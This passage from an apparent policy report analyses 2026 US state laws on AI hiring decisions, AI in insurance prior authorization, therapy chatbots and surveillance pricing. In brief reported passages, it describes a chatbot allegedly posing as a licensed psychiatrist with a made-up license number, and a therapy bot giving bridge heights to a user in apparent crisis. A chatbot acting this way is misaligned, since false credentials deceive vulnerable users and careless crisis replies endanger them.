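If the retailer ignores her, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under SB 189. The attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. She could still sue for discrimination under other laws if she had evidence that the software disfavored applicants because of a protected trait, which a misread résumé alone would not show.

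Under Connecticut's SB 5, she would get a notice that the retailer used AI in hiring. That might prompt her to ask the retailer what went wrong, but Colorado's timetable for an answer or a review would not apply.

In California, SB 947 would not help the applicant because the retailer never employed her. Her rights would come mainly from the automated-decision rules under the state's privacy act, which take effect on January 1, 2027. IAPP says these rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. A large retailer would meet the revenue threshold, and the software probably replaced human judgment in her case, since nobody looked at her application.

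The retailer would then have to give her a detailed notice by the time it collected her information. After the rejection, she could ask how the software had processed her data, what output it had produced and how the retailer had used that output. In general, a business must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if it only assesses whether applicants can do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The retailer would almost certainly claim this exemption, but the accountant could argue that the tool doesn't work because it overlooked two years of experience.

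Her position would be different if the recruiter had read her résumé as well as the score. In California, the regulations would not apply if the recruiter understood the score, considered the other relevant information and had the authority to decide. In Colorado, the act would still be presumed to apply, and the retailer would need evidence that the score had not materially influenced the recruiter. Companies with the same hiring process could therefore have different duties in the two states, and a company hiring in both may need different records for applicants in each.

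### Can notice and review reduce bias?

The critics' main objection to SB 189 is that its individual notices and reviews can work exactly as intended and still leave a biased tool in place. For example, a screening tool might accept 60 percent of male applicants but only 40 percent of equally qualified women because it marks down gaps in employment. Every rejected woman might receive an accurate explanation, and a human reviewer might correctly confirm that her record contains a gap, but the law wouldn't require anyone to compare the two acceptance rates.

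The 2024 act's impact assessments were meant to catch this kind of pattern before it harmed many people. SB 189 does not require anyone to test for it. In its August notice, the Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done, or say that they had done none, but the draft rules did not require this. The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for stronger rules in October.

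Supporters of the new act reply that discrimination is still illegal. SB 189 expressly preserves Colorado's antidiscrimination law and provides that using automated technology is no defense. It also makes clearer that developers can be liable, which should make them somewhat easier to sue. A court must divide fault between the developer and the organization using the software, and neither can generally use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

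The woman in the example might have a good case. Under a long-standing federal guideline, officials generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and 40 percent is only two-thirds of 60 percent. But she would need those figures, and Colorado's explanations would cover only the decision about her. They would at least identify the software and its developer, so people rejected by different companies could find out that those companies used the same tool.

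In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and other applicants at many employers. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed older applicants to join the age discrimination claim. These rulings show that existing law can reach a software supplier, though they did not establish that the software was biased. Mobley first sued in 2023, which shows how slow the process is.

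Enforcing existing law also depends more on private plaintiffs and the states than it once did, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results rather than intentional discrimination. Those agencies would now be less likely to bring a case over a hiring tool that puts women at a disadvantage by marking down employment gaps but was never designed to exclude them.

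The claim that Colorado's old duties were unworkable is hard to test because no company ever had to comply with them. Businesses had fair reason to complain that the act was too broad. A developer cannot easily foresee how every bank, school and employer will use its product, and "reasonable care" gives little guidance until courts have applied it. But these problems are reasons to write a narrower duty, as other places had already done. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

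SB 189 can help a person whose record contains a mistake, and it gives companies reasons to avoid software they cannot explain. But it does much less about a tool that uses accurate data and still treats a whole group unfairly, so the critics are right about the main gap. The 2024 act might have done more, though it too relied entirely on the attorney general for enforcement and gave applicants no right to sue under it.

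The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement SB 189 in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one additional employee's time. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the state has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. Companies do not have to report how often their software rejects one group more than another.

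## How do the new laws limit AI in health insurance and health care?

Colorado's general rules on automated decisions largely exempt insurers and health care providers, and most other states have no such rules. Legislators have mostly regulated AI in health care through separate laws. By midsummer 2026, Manatt Health had counted 29 such laws in 20 states, out of more than 280 bills. One of the two main groups of laws limits health insurers' use of software to deny care, and the other limits chatbots' role in therapy.

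Many of these laws predate the May-to-August period, including the insurance laws that Utah, Washington and Alabama enacted in March and April. Georgia's insurance bill became law on May 5, according to LegiPlex's *Georgia Senate Bill SB444* (2026), and Iowa's governor signed one on May 13, according to LegiList's *HF 2635* (2026).

### From request to denial

Prior authorization is an insurer's advance agreement to cover a treatment. The doctor's office sends the insurer the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and supporting records. Software can check whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the request meets the insurer's clinical criteria for medical necessity. If the request passes both checks, the software may approve it within seconds. Otherwise, the software typically passes it to a nurse or physician working for the insurer or a contractor. The patient or doctor can appeal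 a denial to the insurer and often, after that, to an independent reviewer.

A stroke patient's doctor might request 30 days in a rehabilitation facility, while the insurer's software predicts from the records of similar patients that 14 days will be enough. That may be right on average but wrong for this patient, who lives alone and has a second illness. The request may not mention the illness, or the software may miss it in a scanned letter. The insurer's criteria may also be out of date. Finally, a reviewer with a long queue may accept the 14 days without opening the file, in which case the software's prediction effectively determines the outcome even though a person formally made the decision.

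Short deadlines can add to that risk. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide an ordinary electronic request and one day for an urgent one. Patients benefit from quick answers, but short deadlines also give insurers more reason to automate and reviewers less time to disagree with the software.

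### What counts as human review

Five of the 2026 laws require human involvement when an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, but let insurers automate approvals. This makes sense if the main concern is patients going without treatment, though mistaken approvals also cost money and can expose patients to unnecessary procedures.

| State | Who must be involved in a denial | What the review requires | What insurers must disclose about AI | Rules begin |
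|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | AI may not override the peer's judgment | Nothing specific | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Generally independent medical judgment, and no sole reliance on another source | Whether they use it, to the state, providers, patients and the public | January 1, 2027 |
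| Alabama | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | The professional must make the decision and be able to evaluate the AI's recommendation | Its use, in their written policies, and a yearly certification to the state | October 1, 2026 |
| Washington | A licensed physician or health professional | The reviewer must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The share of denials that AI aided, to the state | June 11, 2026 |
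| Iowa | A physician in the same or a similar specialty, if a physician made the request | The reviewer must sign a statement of specific reasons | Nothing specific | July 1, 2026 for AI; January 1, 2027 for the reviewer |

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) requires the least of the clinician, who must participate in the review but does not expressly have to make the decision. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) sets the strictest requirements for clinicians. From 2027, a physician who denies the stroke patient's request must be trained to treat the condition, give specific reasons in writing, and attest to having the relevant qualifications. The patient's doctor can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days, and a different reviewer must hear any appeal.

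Until those rules start, Iowa's only new limit is that AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. An insurer could try to get around this by arguing that a reviewer's brief glance was a second basis. The statute lets AI conduct the first review and contribute to a denial, although InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds* describes it as prohibiting insurers from using AI to determine whether to deny a request.

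Washington also uses a "sole means" test but adds a list of what the reviewer must consider. A reviewer who accepted the 14-day prediction without reading about the stroke patient's second illness would probably break Washington's law, even though a licensed person made the decision. The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) reaches a similar result without mentioning AI in its standard for reviewers. Its ban on relying solely on "any other source" should cover a contractor's recommendation as well as a computer's. Utah does not expressly require the first reviewer to be a physician, but a physician must hear most appeals that physicians bring.

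None of the five standards sets a minimum review time per case. A fixed minimum would not suit every request, since some need a minute and others an hour. But without one, regulators have to infer from the files whether a reviewer exercised any judgment.

An insurer may also approve only part of a request. Approving a 14-day stay instead of 30 days would count as "modifying" care in Washington and Alabama. Iowa's term is "downgrade", which includes a change to a lower-level service, but it is less clear whether a shorter stay in the same facility qualifies.

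The laws also limit the data behind AI recommendations. In Washington, AI may not base its determination solely on group data and must take the individual's history and circumstances into account. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) has stricter wording, requiring insurers to certify that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset". Machine-learning systems generally learn from many people's records, so a literal reading would rule out most of them. Regulators will more likely read it as a ban on ignoring the individual patient.

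Alabama then makes its requirements much easier to meet by letting an insurer's representative sign an attestation based on "reasonable reliance" on the company's policies, procedures and outside vendors. The clause appears to cover even the rule that a professional must make every denial. The state can still investigate and order corrections, but it can fine an insurer only for repeat violations that amount to a general business pattern, and the maximum fine is $5,000. In such cases it can also suspend or revoke the insurer's license, which is a much greater threat, but regulators would hesitate to do this to a large insurer.

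Disclosure rules differ by state. Utah insurers must tell every enrollee if they use AI to review requests, and must publish their numbers of approvals, denials and appeals. Washington insurers must give both the patient and the doctor the credentials of the person who oversaw a denial. Iowa requires insurers to send the reviewer's credentials only to the doctor, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A general notice that an insurer uses AI doesn't tell patients whether AI affected the decision in their own case. The reviewer's specialty is probably more useful, because the doctor can argue in an appeal that it was a poor match for the patient's condition.

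Doctors' groups strongly supported these laws. The Washington State Medical Association developed that state's bill with the hospital association and a surgical group, according to WSMA (2026), and both chambers passed it unanimously. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) quotes the sponsor, Tina Orwall, as saying that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm. But neither physician involved is neutral, because the reviewer works for the insurer and the one requesting the treatment usually earns money from it.

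Other states passed similar laws, but the trackers' lists of them differ. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists the five laws above plus Colorado's HB 1139 and Illinois's SB 3114. Manatt Health also includes Minnesota and Indiana, which brings the combined list to nine states.

The laws in Illinois and Indiana deal with downcoding, in which an insurer changes the billing code on a claim to a lower-paying one. From 2028, insurers in Illinois may use software to flag a claim, but a person must make or review the decision to downcode it. Because downcoding usually happens after the patient has received care, this requirement protects doctors' income more directly than patients' access to treatment.

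### What the evidence on denials shows

Several investigations before 2026 found that insurers wrongly denied care or reviewed cases very quickly. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. The denials came from 15 large Medicare Advantage companies, which provide private plans for older and disabled people. Physicians and coding experts re-examined the requests and found that 13 percent had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample was not designed to compare decisions made with and without AI.

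KFF, a health policy research organization, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 6.4 percent of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 82 percent of those. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor supplies missing documents.

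ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software flagged tests and procedures that weren't on the company's list of acceptable ones for a diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the tool was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment. The case is still relevant to the new laws because a licensed doctor nominally made every denial. A law that only requires human involvement might not address the same conduct in prior authorization, but Washington's list of things to consider would.

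Evidence on predictive software is suggestive but inconclusive. In 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay, had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but its criteria, contractors and mix of patients may also have changed, so the figures can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

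A class action filed in 2023, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleges that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing care despite an error rate of about 90 percent. That rate is based on denials that patients successfully appealed, so it has the same selection problem as KFF's figure. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

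Most of this evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, which federal law largely prevents states from regulating. States also have little power over health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. Many of the patients whose experiences best support the new laws therefore get no protection from them.

The federal government is itself using AI for prior authorization. Since January 2026, a trial program called WISeR has paid technology companies to review requests for certain services in traditional Medicare in six states, including Washington. Manatt Health reports that federal officials found that Vertix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, had missed the required 72-hour turnaround.

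Washington's reporting rule should provide better data. By October 1 each year, starting in 2026, larger insurers must report what percentage of their denials AI "aided". The first reports cover the previous plan year, before the new limits on AI applied, so they can serve as a baseline. But the reporting section does not define "aided", so one insurer might count every denied request that software had sorted, while another might count only those where AI recommended denial. Insurers also do not have to report whether appeals succeed more often against AI-aided denials, which would best show whether the software makes more mistakes.

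### Posing as a therapist

Some mental health laws restrict what a chatbot or its maker may claim, while others restrict who may provide therapy. Tennessee's SB 1580 is one of the first kind. Since July 1, 2026, anyone who develops or deploys an AI system may not advertise or represent to the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. The law lets private parties sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026). A company could still offer a chatbot for talking about depression in Tennessee if it didn't present the chatbot as a qualified mental health professional.

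Idaho and Nebraska passed narrower rules as part of their chatbot laws, which both take effect in July 2027. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) prohibits operators from "knowingly and intentionally" causing or programming a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care. The Idaho Legislature's statute (2026) uses nearly identical words. Neither provision bans therapy by chatbot. The intent requirement also leaves a large gap, because language models sometimes produce false credentials without being programmed to, and an operator could argue that it never intended the claim.

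Pennsylvania is testing whether existing law can cover such cases. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies under its Medical Practice Act after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. According to Manatt Health, the state is seeking a court order without having to prove that a patient was injured. If Pennsylvania wins, other states with similar licensing laws may not need new AI laws to stop chatbots from impersonating doctors.

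### Limits on providing therapy

Vermont, Maine and Rhode Island restrict the use of AI to provide mental health services. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) bars companies from providing or offering these services to the public, including through AI, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. A company could not comply just by avoiding the word "therapist" in its advertisements. Rhode Island's law, enacted on June 22, also bars licensed providers from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). These laws follow the approach Illinois took in 2025.

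The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) limits how therapists can use AI. Legislators gave it final approval on May 12, and it took effect on August 12. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, write notes and track a client's mood if they take responsibility for reviewing the output. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic communication with a client unless the therapist, client and AI are all interacting in real time. AI can draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. Therapists need a client's written consent to record or transcribe a session with AI, and they cannot turn away a client who refuses.

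For everyone else, the act mainly regulates how companies describe their AI. A company may not represent that its AI provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, or that conversations with it have confidentiality comparable to a therapist's. The confidentiality rule is useful because people may tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a therapist.

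As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) would have made it unlawful for anyone to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The final act does not contain that ban. Colorado House Democrats still describe the law as making sure that a licensed professional delivers psychotherapy. That description is true of the law's rules for therapists but overstates its effect on independent chatbots.

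The act exempts wellness tools, such as journaling apps and breathing exercises, if they disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care and do not diagnose or treat mental disorders. A similar exemption covers products that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared to deliver behavioral health interventions, but these also must not diagnose or treat a disorder. The exemption may therefore exclude the products with the strongest evidence that they work as treatment.

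Starting in January 2027, Colorado's HB 1139 bars insurers from covering psychotherapy delivered by AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on replacing mental health workers with AI.

### Do the bans keep people from useful care?

The best evidence that a therapy chatbot can help comes from a randomized trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained to provide therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to Therabot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31 percent and concerns about weight and body image by 19 percent. Participants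 on the waiting list improved less.

The trial shows that a carefully built chatbot can do better than no treatment over a few weeks, but nobody in the comparison group received therapy, so it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and could intervene, and most commercial services don't offer that oversight.

Less careful products can be dangerous. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues (2025) tested general language models and commercial therapy bots with messages that suggested a crisis. When a user mentioned losing a job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters, one therapy bot answered with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may well respond better.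 The researchers assessed individual replies and did not track whether patients came to harm.

Long-term effects are harder to establish. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people using ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

Critics of the bans object that many people who use a chatbot have no therapist to replace. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government considers short of mental health professionals, and even where therapists are available, many patients cannot afford them. A chatbot costs little and is available at any hour. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a wider tension between protecting consumers from unqualified practitioners and letting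 AI do work that may not require years of training.

Supporters reply that cheap care can still be bad. Colorado Senator Judy Amabile, a sponsor of HB 1195, pointed to lawsuits over deaths and described some AI models as "bad actors claiming to offer low-cost care". People in a crisis also struggle to judge a product's quality, which is one of the usual reasons for licensing therapists. The laws still allow some uses of AI. Colorado exempts many self-help tools, and both Colorado and Vermont allow supervised research.

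The critics of blanket bans have the stronger argument, because the trial evidence suggests that some products help. The supporters are right that Therabot's results are little evidence of how an untested app would perform. A better rule would let companies offer a chatbot as treatment once trials had shown it was safe and effective. Vermont comes close by letting professionals prescribe or recommend software that qualifies as a medical device, according to Manatt Health. In Colorado, a therapist could not use a product like Therabot to treat a client between sessions, but the client could still ask a general chatbot for the same help without supervision.

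Utah is trying supervised use of AI in another area of medicine, prescription renewals. Its AI office has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI for renewals, with a licensed physician reviewing each one in the first phase before it goes to a pharmacy. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that the board had not been consulted and that renewals should remain with licensed practitioners. State officials refused but agreed to consult the board on future health care pilots.

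## Which states limit prices set from personal data?

Surveillance pricing means using a customer's personal data to set the price that customer sees. By December 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had enacted bans, but only Maryland's was in force, and it mostly covers groceries. New York requires a notice. Its legislature passed a much broader ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul is not known to have signed it. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar ban, and Nebraska's bills died in the legislature.

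### From data to price

A store's website or app can record what a shopper looks at, buys and leaves in the cart, and often the shopper's location. The store may add information from data brokers, such as an income estimate. Software, often from an outside supplier, then estimates how much that shopper or a group of similar shoppers would pay. The shopper sees the result as a price on the screen, or as a coupon that other people don't get. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, found that retailers could use even mouse movements in this way, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026).

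Companies can also change prices for everyone at once, without using personal data. For example, a ride-hailing app might charge all its customers more during a storm because demand is higher. This is usually called dynamic pricing, but Maryland's statute uses that term for prices set from personal data.

In a third practice, competitors use the same pricing program, which helps them align their prices. If most landlords in a city give their rents to one program and follow its recommendations, rents may rise together as though the landlords had agreed on them. A ban on using personal data would not prevent this, because landlords may charge every tenant the same rent. New York passed a separate law on landlords' pricing algorithms in 2025, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

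### Maryland's grocery law

Governor Wes Moore signed Maryland's HB 895 on April 28, 2026, just before the period this report covers, and the law took effect on October 1. Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes it as the first US law to restrict personalized pricing directly instead of only requiring disclosure.

Maryland's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) bars food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services from using personal data to set a higher price for one customer or a group of customers. The ban covers only food that is exempt from the state's sales tax, which generally means food sold to be eaten off the premises. A separate rule bars the same businesses from using data about protected traits, such as race or sex, to deny a customer an advantage that others get.

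The exemptions are broad and include promotions, subscriptions, loyalty programs that anyone can join, and differences that reflect shipping costs or local supply and demand. A store may also offer a price in exchange for personal data if the customer consents. *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech*, from the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, calls this a loophole. A store might argue that customers consented when they accepted an app's terms, though few people would knowingly provide data to get a higher price.

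Only the state can enforce Maryland's ban. The attorney general's office must give a company 45 days to fix a violation and cannot act if the company does. Otherwise, fines can reach $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat. Shoppers normally see only their own price, so they may not notice a violation until someone compares prices or examines the software. The office estimated that it needed another lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year, while the Maryland Department of Legislative Services assumed that it would only have to pay for some training and expertise.

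Maryland's original bill covered all merchants and would have required stores to keep each price the same for a whole business day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food-Sector Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). Retailers objected that grocery prices were already the same for every customer. The narrower version passed the Senate 41 to 1 and the House 100 to 31 (Maryland General Assembly, 2026).

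### Connecticut, New Jersey and the bills that failed

Connecticut will bar retail sellers and delivery services from using surveillance pricing, with some exceptions, and require any other business that uses it to tell customers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*. A hotel could probably still set prices from personal data if it disclosed this. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 4 on May 27 and a follow-up bill, HB 5563, on June 4. The rules start on July 1, 2027. Consumer Reports considers them better than Maryland's in several ways but still sees significant gaps.

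New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed on July 23, will ban using personal data to set prices for groceries and some household goods starting August 1, 2027. Legislators narrowed this bill too, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026). But New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing, according to Skadden (2026), so enforcement won't depend only on the attorney general.

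The act also pauses the installation of new electronic shelf labels for a year and bans connecting any such label to surveillance pricing software. A shelf label shows the same price to everyone in front of it, so it is poorly suited to charging individuals different amounts, and the pause seems to guard mainly against future uses. A grocery workers' union also supported the pause as a protection for workers, according to the State of New Jersey.

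Colorado's HB 1210 would have applied to businesses generally and covered wages as well as prices. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2. Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) quotes Polis as arguing that it made sense to address unfair, significantly higher prices, but that this bill would cause many people to lose discounts. The privacy organization EPIC replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted many types of discounts. According to Consumer Reports, these included group discounts, loyalty rewards and discounts for actions that any customer could take.

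Polis was probably right that the bill would have ended some discounts, such as a coupon that software sends to one person because of their browsing history. But a store that sends such coupons to only some shoppers is charging personal prices, which the bill was meant to stop.

Nebraska has no comparable law. Its legislature indefinitely postponed LB 1006, a bill against "predatory pricing", on April 17, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 1006* (2026). The Fair Online Pricing Act, LB 1078, failed the same day. The pricing bill that the governor signed in March, LB 771, concerns dynamic pricing by ride-hailing companies, according to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Nebraska Legislature Bill 771* (2026). A tracker that searches for "dynamic pricing" could easily misclassify it as a surveillance pricing law.

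California's AB 2564 was still pending in August. On November 13, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) did not name California among the states with bans.

### New York's notice and its unsigned ban

New York's 2025 law lets businesses set prices from personal data but requires them to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Shoppers don't learn from this notice whether the price is higher than other people's or which data the algorithm used. If a business ignores a warning from the attorney general, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A federal district court rejected the National Retail Federation's First Amendment challenge to the law, and the federation appealed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

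New York's One Fair Price Act, which the legislature passed on June 4, would ban surveillance pricing in most of the economy. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), has exceptions for insurers, decisions based on creditworthiness, and prices that other laws require or expressly authorize. It would also forbid businesses from collecting or selling personal data for surveillance pricing. Fines would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Legislators removed a private right of action before the bill passed, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026).

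Hochul has until December 31 to decide on the pricing bill. On November 9, Lewis (2026) reported in *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* that Hochul had signed a measure limiting the chatbot features available to children. The pricing bill was still unsigned on November 13. Hochul acted on 61 bills later that month, and the pricing bill is not among the measures Clark (2026) highlights in *Full list*. No decision on it was known in early December. If Hochul signs it, the ban will start 180 days later.

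The final text may also change, because New York governors often negotiate "chapter amendments" with the legislature as a condition of signing a bill. Consumer advocates fear that Hochul will use one to weaken the ban, while the American Economic Liberties Project wants one that restores the right to sue.

The city of Seattle also enacted a ban on such pricing in October. On November 12, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Smalley.

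### One can of formula at three prices

Suppose a large supermarket's website lists a can of infant formula at $10. One shopper has been searching for feeding advice late at night, so the store's software infers that she needs formula urgently and shows her a price of $12. Another shopper pays $9 because he belongs to a free loyalty program that gives every member $1 off.

| Law | $12 because of browsing history | $9 through the loyalty program |
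|---|---|---|
| Maryland, in force | Forbidden, unless an exemption such as consent applies | Allowed |
| Connecticut, from July 2027 | Forbidden for retail sellers, unless an exception applies | Depends on the exceptions |
| New Jersey, from August 2027 | Forbidden | Allowed if the program meets the act's conditions |
| New York's 2025 law, in force | Allowed with a notice | Allowed, with a notice if an algorithm used personal data to set the price |
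| New York's One Fair Price Act, unsigned | Forbidden | Allowed if the store clearly discloses the discount to all members |
| Colorado's HB 1210, vetoed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Both prices are legal in Nebraska because its bills failed. If the item were a $10 desk lamp, Maryland's ban would not apply, but New York's unsigned bill would still forbid the $12 price.

### Raising the list price first

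A store can get the same result by raising the list price to $12 and sending a $2 coupon to all shoppers except those whose browsing suggests they urgently need formula. The anxious parent still pays $12 and most other people still pay $10, but the store can now call the difference a discount.

Maryland's law is vulnerable to this because it forbids a "higher price" without defining the price to use for comparison, and it exempts promotional offers. The state could argue that the coupon is a disguised surcharge, but the store would have a plausible defense.

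New York's bill handles this version of the problem better. It requires any discount to be taken from a "reference price" that the store has openly offered to the public for a reasonably substantial and recent period. A discount based on browsing history would not qualify, even if the reference price were genuine.

But the bill allows discounts based on a customer's past purchases at the same store. The supermarket could charge $12 for months and then offer $3 off to customers who had not bought formula recently, while a parent who bought it every week paid the full price. The supermarket would have to disclose how it used purchase histories and give the discount to everyone who met the stated conditions. The bill also doesn't limit how high the reference price can be, so shoppers who prefer not to join a loyalty program for privacy reasons could pay more.

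The New Jersey business association NJBIA, by contrast, warned that limits on collecting data could end some loyalty programs and coupons. The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), written about an earlier version of New York's bill, accepts that companies should not use personal data to charge people more than the standard price, but opposes restrictions on using it to charge them less. That distinction works only if many customers actually pay the standard price.

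### How common is surveillance pricing?

Tests have shown that people sometimes see different prices for the same product at the same time, but there is much less evidence that personal data is the reason. In the best-known test, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups recruited 437 volunteers to fill identical baskets simultaneously on the grocery service Instacart, and used 193 of the submissions. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that about three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23 percent. The total for the same basket varied by about 7 percent on average.

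Because the volunteers shopped at the same time, changes in demand over the day can't explain the price differences. But Instacart said it had assigned customers to prices at random and did not use personal, demographic or behavioral data to set them. Random assignment would also produce these differences. To tell random prices from prices based on personal data, researchers would have to change one trait, such as browsing history, while keeping everything else the same.

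A San Francisco news outlet came closer to such a test in 2025, when its reporter changed a web browser's apparent location and found that hotel sites charged people in San Francisco more than people in Phoenix for the same New York rooms. This shows that location affected the price, but not that the sites used anything else about the customer. New York City's council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley reports both examples and notes that public evidence of the practice is limited.

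In an earlier study, summarized in January 2025, the FTC examined companies that supply pricing tools and found that grocery stores were among the businesses using data from such suppliers. The study is good evidence of what the tools can do, but it doesn't show how often stores use them to charge individual shoppers more.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. The inquiry also covers whether ride-hailing and delivery companies use personal data to set individual workers' pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Responses are due 45 days after the companies receive the orders, around mid-December. The orders do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

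### Can personal prices help poorer buyers?

The economic case for personal prices is that they can let a store sell to people who could not afford a single price. Suppose a product costs a store $5 to supply, ten customers would pay up to $12, and five poorer customers would pay up to $9. With a single price, the store makes a profit of $70 by charging $12 and selling to ten people, or $60 by charging $9 and selling to all fifteen, so it charges $12 and the poorer customers go without. If it can charge the poorer customers $9 and the others $12, all fifteen can buy the product and nobody pays more than before.

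The result changes if there are five richer customers and ten poorer ones. The store now makes a profit of $35 by charging everyone $12 and $60 by charging everyone $9, so it chooses $9. With personal prices, the five richer customers would each pay $3 more, the poorer customers would gain nothing, and the store's profit would rise to $75.

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, used pricing experiments at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. It found that more than 60 percent of customers would have benefited from personal prices, but customers as a whole would have lost because the others would have paid so much more. Those customers were businesses advertising jobs, so the result is weak evidence of how personal prices would affect families buying food.

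Critics also reply that software estimates what people will pay, not what they can afford. A parent without a car may accept a high price because the next store is too far away, while a richer shopper has the time and transport to look elsewhere. In that case, the poorer buyer would pay more under personal pricing. Competition between stores limits this, but less for people with few alternatives.

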